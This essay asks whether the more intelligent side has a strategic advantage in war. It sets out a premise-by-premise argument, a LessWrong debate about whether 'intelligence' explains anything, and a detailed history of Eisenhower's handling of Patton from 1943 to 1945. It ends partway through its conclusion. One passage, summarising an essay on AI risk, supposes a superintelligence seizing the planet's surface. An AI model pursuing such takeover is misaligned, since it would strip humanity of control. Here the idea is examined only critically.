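# Does the More Intelligent Side Have a Strategic Advantage in War?

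## What it means to say that the more intelligent side has an advantage in war

To say that the more intelligent side has an advantage in war is to say that a commander, government or other actor with much greater mental ability than its rivals is more likely, because of that ability, to get what it wants from a war against them. Writers since antiquity have admired Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who destroyed a larger Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, for outthinking his opponents. Modern states send their officers to staff colleges partly because they believe trained judgment wins campaigns. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have used the claim to argue that a machine much cleverer than any human would prevail in any conflict with humanity.

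Hardly anyone denies that the more intelligent side has some advantage in war. A general who can read a map is better off than one who cannot. People disagree about how large the advantage is, what odds it can overcome, and whether it keeps growing as the gap in ability widens. Hannibal's career shows why quick answers are risky, since he won the battle of Cannae but Carthage lost the war.

### Terms

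Intelligence is the mental ability to learn, predict and choose well across many kinds of problem. A gunner who can aim a howitzer perfectly but do nothing else has a valuable skill, but it is too narrow to count as intelligence. Armies also use the word "intelligence" for reports about the enemy. Those reports are information, meaning what an actor knows about the enemy and the situation, and clever and stupid commanders alike can receive it. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, Union soldiers found a copy of Confederate general Robert E. Lee's marching orders in a Maryland field. Their commander, George McClellan, suddenly knew far more about Lee's army than he had the day before, but he was no more intelligent. Someone who looks only at the result of a battle can easily mistake the effect of a lucky find for the effect of a general's intelligence.

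A strategic advantage is a better chance of achieving one's war aims, or the same chance with smaller losses, than an otherwise identical actor would have. The comparison is with that hypothetical actor, not with the enemy. If cleverer leaders raise a small country's chance of keeping its independence from 10 percent to 25 percent, they have given it a large strategic advantage, even though the country will probably still fall. A decisive advantage is one so large that no rival or coalition of rivals could prevent the actor from getting its way.

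War is fought at several levels at once. *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations* (Millett, Murray and Watman, 1987) distinguishes four. At the tactical level, forces fight individual battles. At the operational level, they conduct campaigns, each a series of battles meant to defeat enemy forces in a particular area and period. At the strategic level, leaders use campaigns to win the war, and at the political level they choose its aims and maintain the support it needs. Millett and colleagues focus mostly on armed forces, so for them political effectiveness is an army's success in getting money, factories and recruits from its own government. In the American war against Germany, the total defeat of Germany was a political aim, and bombing German industry was a strategic choice made to achieve it.

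Being good at one level of war can hurt a side at another. Millett and colleagues suggest that American forces in South Vietnam might have fought better tactically by closing with the enemy instead of relying so heavily on artillery and air power, but more Americans would probably have died, which would have reduced support at home. They also ask why Japan's leaders in 1941 expected that even perfect opening operations in the Pacific would lead to a victorious peace with the United States. Planning those operations more cleverly could not have solved that problem. *On Operational Leadership* (Vego 2015) argues that wars are decided at the operational and strategic levels, not by tactics. If that is right, brilliance on the battlefield is weak evidence of a strategic advantage.

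### Whose intelligence?

"The more intelligent side" could mean the side with the more intelligent leader, staff or population. People often switch between these meanings, but the three affect war quite differently.

A leader's intelligence directly affects only the decisions the leader can attend to personally. No general can plan the movement of a hundred thousand men alone, so a staff does it, and an organisation can choose well or badly in ways that its members' individual abilities do not predict. Millett and colleagues warn that adding up the effectiveness of hundreds of small units does not show how the whole force will perform. They quote the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought the main object of organisation was to shield people from unexpected demands on their judgment. On this view, good organisation can partly substitute for clever soldiers.

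A military can also be unintelligent as an organization without any of its officers being stupid. In the late 1930s the Whitehead firm at Fiume, then an Italian port, developed a torpedo that aircraft could drop, which had an obvious use in the Mediterranean. According to Millett and colleagues, the Italian services showed no interest, and the firm eventually sold it to the Germans. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Italy outspent France on its forces between 1935 and 1938. The Italian services as a body were bad at noticing what their own industry could do for them.

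A population's intelligence takes even longer to have an effect. The podcaster and essayist Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick nonetheless helped Britain build a global empire. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that IQ, a score on standard mental tests, correlates only modestly with a person's income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The national correlation needs caution because rich and well-governed countries also have better schools and healthier children, both of which raise test scores, so the causation could run in either direction or both.

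Comparing a clever side with a dull side "at equal resources" requires deciding what counts as a resource. By the time a war starts, a population's inventiveness has already produced steel, ships and engines, which look like material resources. Millett and colleagues even list the intellectual qualities of military leaders among an armed force's resources, alongside money and industry. The cleanest rule is to count everything a side has when the war begins as a resource, except the minds of the people making its decisions. Under that rule, the claim is about leaders and their staffs, and the population counts mostly as a resource. The rule does leave out the effect of what a clever population invents during a long war.

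### Three strengths of the claim

Let *P*(*g*, *r*) be the probability that an actor achieves its war aims, where *g* is its lead in intelligence over its enemies and *r* is the ratio of its material resources to theirs. "The more intelligent side has an advantage" can then mean three quite different things.

The modest claim is that intelligence helps, all else being equal, so *P* rises as *g* rises with *r* fixed. Vego's statement that military success depends on leaders' experience and good judgment is roughly a version of this claim, although an officer can be experienced without being intelligent.

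The offsetting claim is that intelligence can outweigh a sizeable material inferiority. In symbols, there is some lead *g*, of a size that occurs between human commanders, for which *P*(*g*, ½) is at least as large as *P*(0, 1). A side with that lead and half the enemy's resources does at least as well as a side with equal resources and no lead. The one-half is an arbitrary example of a sizeable inferiority.

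The decisive claim is that a large enough gap in intelligence decides the outcome. As *g* grows, *P* approaches 1 even when *r* is small, and even when *r* compares the actor with all its rivals combined. Hardly anyone believes this about human generals, but it comes up in discussions of superintelligence, an artificial system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* takes its title from the computer security term for gaining access rights beyond those one started with. The essay tentatively suggests that a sufficient lead in intelligence over the other players allows sudden jumps in power. Its speculative example is a superintelligence that invents molecular-scale machinery and seizes the surface of the planet. The essay leaves open whether any individual human has made such a drastic and rapid jump since people began to allocate resources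 by rank and right.

Evidence for one of these claims does not transfer to the others. *P* could rise with intelligence and then level off, in which case the modest claim is true and the decisive claim is false. *P* could also be nearly flat across the human range and rise steeply beyond it. The decisive claim would then be true even if intelligence had made little difference in centuries of human warfare, which is why its defenders use comparisons such as a human general against a dog. Anyone who defends the decisive claim with anecdotes about Hannibal, or attacks it with anecdotes about clever generals who lost, is making an assumption about how *P* behaves outside the range anyone has observed.

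### The argument in five premises

The case for an advantage from intelligence can be set out as a chain:

1. Decisions, and not only resources and chance, shape the outcomes of wars.
2. More intelligent actors make better decisions in war.
3. Better decisions can offset fewer resources against an enemy who adapts.
4. The actor can get its decisions carried out.
5. The advantage keeps growing as the gap in intelligence widens.

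The modest claim needs premises 1, 2 and 4. The offsetting claim needs premise 3 as well, and the decisive claim needs all five.

Premise 1 is false of some wars. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in the winter of 1939, the Finns had far fewer resources and lost, although Millett and colleagues judge that they ran their operations more effectively than the Soviets did. Perhaps no decision by the Finnish command could have won the war. Where resources settle the outcome whatever anyone decides, a more intelligent leader on the weaker side can at most reduce the losses. That still counts as a strategic advantage under the definition above.

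Premise 2 depends on psychology. Choosing well in war takes knowledge of war, nerve, stamina and a sense of what tired soldiers can do, and it is an open question how closely these are tied to general mental ability. Premise 3 depends largely on the word "adapts". A clever plan for crossing a river works as well the second time as the first because the river does not change in response to the plan, but an enemy can learn from a plan and then copy it, prepare for it or retreat out of its reach.

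Premise 4 is easy to forget. A plan has no effect until thousands of people act on it, and they act because they trust, fear or feel bound to obey the person giving the order. Even a general as gifted as George Patton kept his command in the Second World War only because his superior, Dwight Eisenhower, chose to keep him. Premise 5 can fail because in some tasks, extra skill stops helping beyond a certain point. A genius cannot beat a competent ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, since both can already play perfectly. Nobody can tell from the history of human generals how much better than the best of them it is possible to be at war.

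Each of the five premises can be true to different degrees, and weakness in any one reduces the final advantage. If a leader makes much better decisions than the enemy but subordinates carry out only half of them, much of the advantage is lost before the fighting starts.

The word "intelligent" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. The mathematician Häggström (2021) addresses this issue in a different argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had objected that the standard case for extinction risk from AI uses "intelligence" to mean a broad set of human-like mental abilities in its first premise and skill at reaching whatever goals one has in its second. Häggström agrees that an argument cannot switch meanings partway through, but he answers that skill at reaching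 goals works for both premises.

In an argument about war, that way out has a cost. Premise 2 becomes true by definition.

### The danger of circularity

Häggström quotes two well-known definitions of the goal-reaching kind. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stuart Russell, also an AI researcher, considers an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. If we apply such a definition to a war, the more intelligent side is evidently the one that achieved its goals. Saying that this side won because it was more intelligent is then circular, like the explanation in Molière's play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Such a definition also has odd consequences. As Patel remarks, it makes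 Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success across a wide range of environments, so winning one war is weak evidence of it. Russell judges an action by what it was likely to achieve given what the actor had perceived, which excludes the effects of luck and differences in information. Someone's record in trade, diplomacy, engineering and chess could be used to predict how they would do at war, and the prediction could turn out wrong. The claim that the more intelligent side has an advantage is circular only when the war itself is the evidence of intelligence. For dead generals, however, the wars are very often most of the evidence available.

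Biologists have had the same problem with "survival of the fittest". *Fitness as a Function* (Byerly, 1986) notes that critics of Darwin have repeatedly called the phrase a tautology, which it is if the fittest organisms are simply those that survive and breed. According to the entry on fitness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the success of Darwin's whole explanation depends on what "fitness" means. Byerly separates three meanings: the rate at which a genotype actually increases relative to others, the built-in properties that make an organism well adapted, and a propensity to leave offspring, which may not be realized in a given case. For a general, the counterparts are the record of victories, the mental traits the general brings to the job, and the underlying chance of winning. The claim about intelligence and war is that the traits raise the chance of winning, and the record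 is a noisy sign of that chance. Defining the traits by the record would make the claim a tautology too.

Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, interviewed people about the risks of AI from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). In *The Futility of Intelligence*, posted on the forum, Kruel (2012) complained that people there kept saying an advanced AI would have an "intelligence advantage" as if the phrase explained the advantage. He adapted the complaint from one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had made about the word "emergence". Kruel thought that people learn nothing from such an explanation, because it rules out no outcome and leads to no new prediction.

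Kruel proposed two tests of whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a claim. The first is to delete the word and see whether any information is lost. "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology", which is just as informative. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic" and see whether the reader knows any less. In military history, "Lee used his intelligence to divide his army and strike the enemy's flank" likewise loses nothing when shortened to "Lee divided his army and struck the enemy's flank".

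One of the people who replied to Kruel found a weakness in the deletion test. The word "intelligence" can be deleted without loss only when the sentence already names the method. The sentence "she will use her intelligence to find some way of winning that we have not thought of" names no method. Without the mention of intelligence, it only asserts that she will find a way and doesn't explain why she is likely to. Most actual claims about clever commanders are like this, because nobody who backs a good general before a campaign knows what the general will do.

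Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger then writing as Yvain, disputed the main point. He wrote that "The cheetah won because it was fast" is a good explanation even though it leaves out the muscles, because it rules out a head start and lazy competitors. In the same way, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out the possibilities that Lee had overwhelming numbers, had better weapons or was merely lucky. An explanation can be informative without going down to the lowest level, just as a history of the First World War doesn't need to begin with the electrons in the assassin's brain.

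Alexander is right that the sentence has content, since it could be false. But it excludes too few other explanations. Even if numbers, weapons and luck don't explain Lee's victories, he could have won through courage, long experience, good information, an able staff, or because his opponent was worse than average, so attributing the victories to intelligence is a guess.

Another participant in the thread raised the problem of luck. Troops are easy to count, and one can estimate the value of better weapons from rates of fire and speed of supply. But the only way to measure skill directly is to make the same generals fight repeatedly, as chess players do to earn their ratings. Until someone does that, an outside observer can't tell skill from luck. If battles were coin tosses, one general in sixteen would win four out of four, and every general who did so would still have an explanation for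 his success.

Alexander replied that this still leaves a 93 percent chance that the general is skilled, if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with. (The exact figure is 16/17, or 94 percent.) This calculation assumes that a skilled general never loses an even battle and that half of all generals are skilled. The other participant asked where the starting figure of one half came from. If only one general in twenty is skilled, the chance falls to 46 percent. If skilled generals also win only 70 percent of even battles, which would still be remarkable, it falls to about 17 percent. Whether the four victories are good evidence of skill therefore depends on how common skilled generals are and how often they win even battles, and nobody in the discussion knew either number.

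In a follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel conceded that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but repeated his complaint that the concept is too vague for anyone to estimate how probable or how large an AI's advantage would be. He compared it to the scripts of *Star Trek*. According to one of the show's writers, they would write "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution and let consultants fill in the jargon later. A reader replied with a better comparison. If someone asks where their keys are and is told only that the keys exist, the answer is useless to them but not meaningless, because the keys might have been destroyed.

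Alexander and Kruel each seem partly right. Alexander showed that intelligence can be a real explanation of a victory, competing with other real explanations. But Kruel's objection about the size of the advantage still stands, and size is what separates the modest claim from the offsetting and decisive ones. Showing that intelligence is worth a second army, and not just that it helps, requires measuring its effect, which a win-loss record cannot do without circular reasoning.

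So anyone who wants to test the claim has to measure intelligence independently of victory. Alexander suggested looking at a general's skill at chess and wargames, what other generals thought of his tactics, and his grades at West Point, the American military academy. The other participant doubted that skill at chess has much to do with skill at war, and pointed to the halo effect, the habit of assuming that people who succeed at one thing must be good at everything. Generals who give their opinion after the war know who won, which can bias their judgment. Grades and test scores from before the war are much less vulnerable to this bias, though they measure something narrower.

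How well a side fought can be judged separately from whether it won. Millett and colleagues insist that victory is a result of what an armed force does, not a characteristic of the force. They rate the Germans of 1941 to 1945, like the Finns, as operationally more effective than the Soviets who beat them. Millett and Murray later edited 21 case studies from the era of the two world wars, which graded the major powers from A to F at each of the four levels. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* reports that Britain got mostly Ds for strategy and tactics, though it was on the winning side in both wars. These grades are not the measurements needed to test the claim, because the historians who gave them knew who had won and because effectiveness is broader than intelligence. They do show that a winner can be graded poorly, which would be impossible under the circular definition.

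## How Eisenhower disciplined Patton, 1943 to 1945

Dwight Eisenhower explained his decisions about George Patton in letters and cables as he made them, so readers can check what he knew at each decision and what else he could have done. This is useful because winning a war can make a general's earlier decisions look wiser than they were. Popular accounts tend to treat Eisenhower's handling of Patton as consistently shrewd, saying that he punished a gifted but unstable subordinate just enough, used Patton's disgrace to fool the Germans, and then sent him to fight in France.

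### Two hospital visits in Sicily

The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943. Patton commanded the American Seventh Army and Bernard Montgomery the British Eighth Army. Eisenhower had overall command from North Africa. The US Army's official history of the campaign, in ibiblio's *Chapter XXI*, describes him as a sort of chairman of the board who had little influence once his three British deputies had agreed. Patton drove his army hard, partly because he wanted to reach the port of Messina before Montgomery.

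On 3 August Patton toured the 15th Evacuation Hospital near Nicosia, praising the wounded. Then he came to Private Charles Kuhl, who had no visible wound. Doctors had preliminarily diagnosed him with moderately severe anxiety. Most soldiers still called this shell shock, and Patton didn't believe in it. When Patton asked what was wrong, Kuhl said he guessed he couldn't take it. Patton cursed him, slapped his face with a pair of gloves and threw him out of the tent. Kuhl turned out to have malaria and chronic dysentery.

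Two days later Patton told his senior commanders to keep such men out of hospitals and to court-martial those who would not fight. John Lucas, a general who reported to Eisenhower, had been standing beside Patton during the slap and saw nothing serious in it. Lucas returned to North Africa on 6 August and did not mention it.

On 10 August, at the 93rd Evacuation Hospital, Patton found Private Paul Bennett of the field artillery shivering on his cot. Bennett said it was his nerves and began to sob. Patton called him a coward, waved a pistol in his face and hit him. He started to leave, saw Bennett crying, came back and hit him again, hard enough to knock off his helmet liner. The hospital's commander, Colonel Donald Currier, then stepped between them.

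Currier sent a report to Omar Bradley, who commanded a corps under Patton. Bradley had it locked in a safe. The next headquarters up was Patton's own, and writing directly to Eisenhower would have meant going over Patton's head. But the doctors had their own reporting channel, and a detailed account of both incidents reached Eisenhower through it on 16 August.

War correspondents had also heard the story, and *Time* magazine later credited a correspondent's report with prompting Eisenhower to act. By Eisenhower's account, the medical report reached him first, and he had already written to Patton when the journalists came to him. The official history also puts the medical report first.

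### The reprimand and the decision to keep him

*Newsweek*'s article of 6 December 1943, reprinted in *1943. General Patton's Shell Shock Scandal* (2016), lists what military law allowed Eisenhower to do. He could court-martial Patton for assault, dismiss him for conduct unbecoming an officer, or admonish him. He could also relieve Patton of command without a trial, which American commanders did to generals fairly often in that war.

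Eisenhower responded with a private letter dated 17 August, the day Patton entered Messina. He accepted that war sometimes calls for harsh measures, but wrote that this did not excuse brutality or abuse of the sick. If the allegations were largely true, he would have to "seriously question your good judgment and your self-discipline", and he had serious doubts about Patton's future usefulness. He ordered Patton to make amends to the people concerned. He gave Patton a chance to deny the charges and announced no formal investigation, but he sent Lucas and the theatre's inspector general to Sicily to look into them.

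Patton did not deny anything, and he apologised to both soldiers and to the hospital staff. He also toured the Seventh Army's divisions, expressing regret for any occasion when he had been too harsh. But he does not seem to have thought he had done much wrong. In private he wrote that his motive had been correct and that he regretted making "Ike mad". In his reply to Eisenhower on 29 August, he described a friend who had lost his nerve in the same way in the First World War and killed himself years later. Patton believed that a sharp rebuke at the time would have saved him. After each slap, Patton had told the officers with him that he had probably saved an immortal soul.

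Eisenhower now had to decide whether to relieve Patton. As he explained that November in *Report by Gen. Eisenhower on the Patton incident* (1943), the question was whether the incidents had damaged Patton's standing in his army so badly that he had to go, even if that meant losing "his unquestioned value as commander of an assault force". So the decision depended heavily on what the Seventh Army thought of Patton, which Eisenhower could find out. The inspector general reported that the men generally knew about the incidents, thought Patton had done a splendid job overall, and had suffered no great harm.

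Other evidence about the troops is less favourable to Patton. One correspondent told Eisenhower's headquarters that at least 50,000 American soldiers in Sicily would shoot Patton if they had the chance. Major General Michael Reynolds writes for Warfare History Network that the men of the 1st Infantry Division heard Patton's apology in stony silence. In the 9th Division, one regiment cheered him until he left in tears, while another floated inflated condoms over his head. The figure of 50,000 was obviously an angry person's guess. But soldiers have reasons to be polite when an inspector general asks about their army commander, so the finding of "no great harm" probably erred in Patton's favour.

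The fighting in Sicily was over by then, so relieving Patton could not have hurt that campaign. According to the official history, Eisenhower wanted Patton "saved for service in the great battles still facing us in ..." and considered him the best "ground gainer" the Allies had yet developed. His high opinion of Patton rested on a short record. Patton had led a corps briefly in Tunisia and an army for thirty-eight days in Sicily, where his most famous advance was on Palermo, which the official history calls a relatively empty objective. The same history still says he did a masterful job of turning the Seventh Army into a fighting force. American patrols entered Messina in the morning, about two hours after the last Germans had crossed to the mainland, and nearly 40,000 German troops escaped from the island. The historians blame the escape on the lack of any joint Allied plan to stop it, and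 Patton was not responsible for that lack.

### Keeping the story quiet

Eisenhower called in the reporters who had brought the story from Sicily and told them what he had done about it and why he was keeping Patton. They agreed not to file it. They could still have filed at any time, so he was relying on their goodwill and that of every other correspondent in the theatre, most of whom knew at least something about it.

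How much Eisenhower told his superiors is less clear. On 24 August he wrote to George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff in Washington, crediting Patton's energy and determination for the success in Sicily. Reynolds says that Eisenhower hid the full details from Washington. According to other accounts, he told Marshall in the same letter about two incidents and the order to apologise. Both can be true if Eisenhower mentioned the incidents but left out the worst details.

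The story stayed out of the news for three months. On 21 November the columnist Drew Pearson broadcast a garbled version of it on American radio. Eisenhower's headquarters in Algiers made things worse by first denying that Eisenhower had reprimanded Patton, which was accurate only in the narrowest sense. *Soldier Struck* (1943), in New Zealand's *Nelson Evening Mail*, reported the explanation headquarters then had to give. A spokesman said that a "reprimand" meant official military punishment, which Patton had not received, but that Eisenhower had "mercilessly castigated" him. *Newsweek* thought the Army's handling of the story "wretched".

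Eisenhower reported to Washington on 26 November. He called Patton's conduct indefensible and defended the decision to keep him. He wrote that Patton had cuffed one soldier and only upbraided the other, though the medical report he had received in August described blows to both. He also left out the pistol. In December the War Department sent the Senate a fuller report. According to a newspaper account collected in *America at war! (1941–)*, it disclosed the 3 August slap and a threat Patton had made to a soldier whose swollen ankles kept him from wearing leggings.

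Members of Congress disagreed about Patton, though not along party lines. The *Pittsburgh Press* quoted two Republican congressmen from New York. Bernard Kearney, a retired National Guard general, called Patton "unfit and dangerous for duty", while Hamilton Fish thought the apology was enough and that more controversy would hurt morale. One influential service journal wanted Patton relieved, and another objected to the suppression of the news. The government had received about 1,500 letters by mid-December, some supporting Patton and others opposing him.

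Secretary of War Henry Stimson had sent Eisenhower's report to the Senate's Military Affairs Committee with a covering letter. He argued mainly that the decision was Eisenhower's to make, because the War Department chose its theatre commanders carefully, gave them full authority and held them responsible for results. The committee, which was considering Patton's promotion in permanent rank from colonel to major general, was not satisfied. It postponed the promotion and asked for more information. Eisenhower had kept Patton because the troops seemed not to mind, and the committee asked whether that was still true now that the whole country knew. Eisenhower, whose report had already mentioned that Patton's soldiers greeted him with thunderous applause, refused to change his mind.

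### Bradley gets the senior command

Patton kept his rank but lost most of his army. He spent the autumn in a palace in Palermo while other commands took his divisions. Eisenhower had already planned to break up the Seventh Army and had told Patton that it would not take part in the invasion of Italy, so Armchair General is only partly right to describe Patton's idle autumn as punishment for the slaps. Without the scandal, Eisenhower might have found him another command sooner.

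The choice of Bradley is harder to interpret. In September 1943 the Army picked him to command the First Army, which would make the American landings in northern France, and to prepare the army group that would later control several American armies there. Patton, who was senior to Bradley and had been his superior in Sicily, believed he had lost the job because of the slaps. Eisenhower later pointed out that the decision came well before the scandal broke, but he had known about the slaps since 16 August, so they could still have influenced it.

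Eisenhower had other reasons for preferring Bradley. He thought Patton had a driving power that Bradley lacked, but he considered Bradley's calm and consistency more important in a commander who had to work with allies and manage other generals. In January 1944, at his first London press conference after returning to Britain, Eisenhower named Bradley senior commander of American ground forces in the country, as *Time* reported.

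On 29 December 1943 Eisenhower told Marshall that he would in no event advance Patton "beyond Army command". An army commander fights campaigns under someone else's direction. Eisenhower wanted to use Patton's talents at that level but did not trust him above it. In January he summoned Patton to England to train the newly formed Third Army, which would go to France after Bradley had secured a foothold.

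### Knutsford

On 25 April 1944, about six weeks before the Normandy landings, Patton spoke at the opening of a club for American soldiers in Knutsford, England. Newspapers reported that he had said Britain and America were destined to rule the world. According to Eisenhower's information, Patton had also included Russia, had spoken to about sixty people, and had not known that a reporter was present. The *Washington Post* gave little weight to the point about Russia, writing that Patton had "progressed from simple assault on individuals to collective assault on entire nationalities".

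Marshall worried first about the Senate, where a list of permanent promotions was about to go through. On 26 April he cabled that he feared Patton had stopped them all. *The Light of Battle Was in Their Eyes*, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, reprints the messages that followed. They show Eisenhower much closer to dismissing Patton than he seems to have been in 1943, though he considered this offence smaller. He wrote on 29 April that it could have happened to almost anybody, but he was weary of the trouble Patton caused and was "seriously contemplating the most drastic action". He asked Marshall whether keeping Patton would damage public confidence in the War Department.

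Marshall replied that he was considering the matter "on a purely business basis". He weighed the bad publicity against Patton's experience, saying that Patton was the only army commander available for the job who had fought Rommel and had led large landings followed by a rapid pursuit. This overstated Patton's experience against Rommel, who left Africa within days of Patton taking over the American corps in Tunisia. Marshall named Courtney Hodges as a possible replacement and left the choice to Eisenhower. On 1 May he went further and told Eisenhower to ignore the War Department's position and consider only the invasion. Eisenhower could send Patton home, hold him in Britain without a command, or keep him in command.

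Patton reported to Eisenhower that same morning. *George S. Patton Diary entry* (1944) gives his version. He offered to go quietly if keeping him would hurt Eisenhower. Eisenhower answered that the danger was to Patton himself, and that he did not want to lose a fighting army commander. Patton said that if the Army reduced him to colonel, he demanded one of the assault regiments as a right. He also told Eisenhower that the invasion plan was bad because the front was too narrow. Patton would have made three separate attacks across at least ninety miles. He wrote that Eisenhower replied, "Don't I know it, but what can I do?"

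Patton also wrote that Eisenhower claimed his hand was being forced from the United States. The cables do not support this, since Marshall had left the decision to Eisenhower two days earlier. Patton may have misunderstood, or Eisenhower may have found it easier to blame Washington for a "savage" letter he had sent to an old friend. The letter warned that if Patton embarrassed the government or the headquarters again, "I will relieve you instantly from command". The Marshall Foundation, which holds Marshall's papers, says Eisenhower sent the letter after reaching his decision. However, the published messages show that he sent Marshall a copy on 29 April, while the case was still open.

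On 3 May Eisenhower told Marshall that he would keep Patton, because relieving him would mean losing his experience of commanding an army in battle and his ability to get the most out of soldiers in an attack. Three days later Eisenhower was still complaining about the hours that such cases took up. He also mentioned Major General Henry Miller, who had announced in a crowded hotel dining room that the invasion would start by 15 June. Eisenhower sent Miller home at a reduced rank. Miller's breach of security was more dangerous than Patton's offence, and Miller was much easier to replace.

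### The invented army group

While Patton was training an army in England, the Allies pretended that he commanded a much bigger one. They wanted the Germans to keep strong forces around Calais, across the narrowest part of the Channel, and to go on expecting the main attack there even after troops had landed in Normandy. So they invented the First United States Army Group in south-east England, with Patton as its nominal commander, and used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to make it seem real. The German Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais even after the landings on 6 June.

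In the popular version, the deception worked because of Patton. TheCollector's *Why the German High Command Feared General George Patton*, for example, says that Allied headquarters chose to "weaponize the German fear of his reputation". The Germans supposedly feared Patton more than any other Allied general and could not believe that the Americans had sidelined their best commander for slapping a private, so they assumed that the scandal was a trick and that he would lead the invasion.

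The historian Harry Yeide went through the surviving German records for his book *Fighting Patton* and did not find that the Germans feared Patton. He summarised the results in an article, *The Myth of Germany's Obsession with Patton* (2014). When Patton took over the American corps in Tunisia in March 1943, Yeide found no sign that the Germans knew who he was. Their first mention of him, in mid-May, recorded that he had taken command of the corps, which he had already left. A June report called him energetic, in one of many passing comments on Allied commanders. His race to Palermo did not impress the German commanders in Sicily, because they had already abandoned the territory he was crossing.

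The dates also rule out the popular version, in which Patton's appointment led the Germans to expect the invasion at Calais. By 23 March 1944 they had connected Patton with the invented army group, but on 1 April they still thought he might be commanding the First or Ninth Army. They settled on him as the army group's commander only in mid-May, months after they had concluded that the invasion would come at Calais or in Belgium.

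Yeide's case rests partly on what is missing from German records, and not all of those records survived. A famous commander may also have made the invented army group more believable after the real landings began, when the Germans had to decide whether to move troops away from Calais. Still, Yeide looked at reports from theatre headquarters down to divisions, and an obsession with Patton ought to have left some trace there. The deception also continued after Patton left for France in July, when the Allies gave the imaginary command to another American general, Lesley McNair.

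Yeide concluded that the Germans regarded Patton as a formidable opponent but not as "the key to Allied intentions", according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Fighting Patton*. The New York Journal of Books review notes that German commanders praised his competence after the war. By then they had seen what he did in France, so their praise is poor evidence of what they thought in the spring of 1944.

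The idea of using Patton as a decoy came from Marshall, two months after the slaps. On 21 October 1943 he wrote to Eisenhower that Patton's movements seemed to be of great importance to the Germans, and suggested sending him somewhere conspicuous. Eisenhower replied that the idea had merit and that "this possibility had not previously occurred to me". Patton then went to Corsica, Malta and Cairo. Yeide found no evidence that the Germans paid attention to the trips, or that Marshall had any basis for his assumption.

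Eisenhower did not keep Patton in August 1943 to deceive anyone. He had planned to break up the Seventh Army anyway, and doing so left a well-known general without troops to lead in battle. Marshall then thought of using him for deception. The Germans already expected an attack at Calais, which was lucky for the Allies, and the deception was meant to keep them expecting it. The Knutsford affair was also unplanned, but newspaper reports of it revealed that Patton was in England.

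### The Third Army in France and Germany

Patton's Third Army went into action on 1 August 1944, almost a year after his last battle. By then the Americans had broken through the German line in Normandy, and Patton's task was the rapid pursuit Marshall had described. He drove around the German flank and across France, and by 31 August he had reached the Moselle River, just short of Metz, where he ran out of petrol and stopped. Hodges, whom Marshall had suggested as Patton's replacement, took over the First Army, also on 1 August, so Eisenhower used both men.

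When petrol ran short, Eisenhower had to choose between favouring Patton in the south, favouring Montgomery in the north, and dividing the supplies. He gave Montgomery the main drive. The notes to the Marshall Foundation's *Tape 13* (2014), an interview with Marshall, record the bitter argument that followed. Patton's supporters said he could have reached Berlin in September 1944 with the northern fuel, while Montgomery's said he could at least have crossed the Rhine with Patton's. Montgomery's attempt to reach the Rhine crossing at Arnhem failed that month. Eisenhower's decision shows that he valued Patton's speed without letting it decide his strategy, though it was not a disciplinary measure.

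In December 1944, when the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, Patton turned much of his army north in a few days and reached the surrounded American garrison at Bastogne. The following March he sent about 300 men far behind German lines to free a prison camp at Hammelburg, where his son-in-law was held. The Germans killed or captured nearly all of the men he sent. The raid gave Eisenhower another possible reason to remove Patton, but Eisenhower kept him in command, and in April Patton became a four-star general.

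### Removal in autumn 1945

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, Patton's army occupied Bavaria and he became responsible for governing it. Allied policy was to remove Nazis from public office. Patton thought this was impractical, and his administration left many of them in office because they knew how to run things. Washington was also pressing Eisenhower over the poor treatment of Jewish survivors in camps in the American zone, and several of those camps were in Patton's territory.

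On 22 September Patton told reporters that joining the Nazi party had been rather like joining the Democrats or the Republicans at home. The remark caused an uproar in the United States. Eisenhower summoned him to Frankfurt and on 28 September told him he would lose command of the Third Army. Lucian Truscott, who had led a division under Patton in Sicily, replaced him in early October.

Patton's offence was again a remark to the wrong audience, but this time he was also openly at odds with the policy he was supposed to carry out. In 1943 and 1944 Eisenhower had weighed the embarrassment against his need for Patton in the battles still to come. Now there was no campaign left to fight, and Patton's job in Bavaria was to run a civil administration, where his skill at attacking was of little use.

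Even then Eisenhower avoided sending him home in disgrace. He gave Patton the Fifteenth Army, which by that time was mostly a headquarters staff writing a study of the war in Europe. Patton held that post until December, when he was fatally injured in a car accident near Mannheim.

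## What the Patton case can and cannot show about intelligence

Someone could cite Eisenhower's handling of Patton as evidence that the more intelligent side has an advantage in war. Their best argument would be roughly this. Eisenhower had to weigh military discipline, American public opinion, the alliance with Britain and Patton's value as a fighter. A less able superior would have considered only one of these and either dismissed Patton or ignored the offence. Eisenhower rebuked Patton, kept him, and had him ready for the pursuit across France in August 1944. On this argument, Eisenhower's intelligence gave the Allies a strategic advantage.

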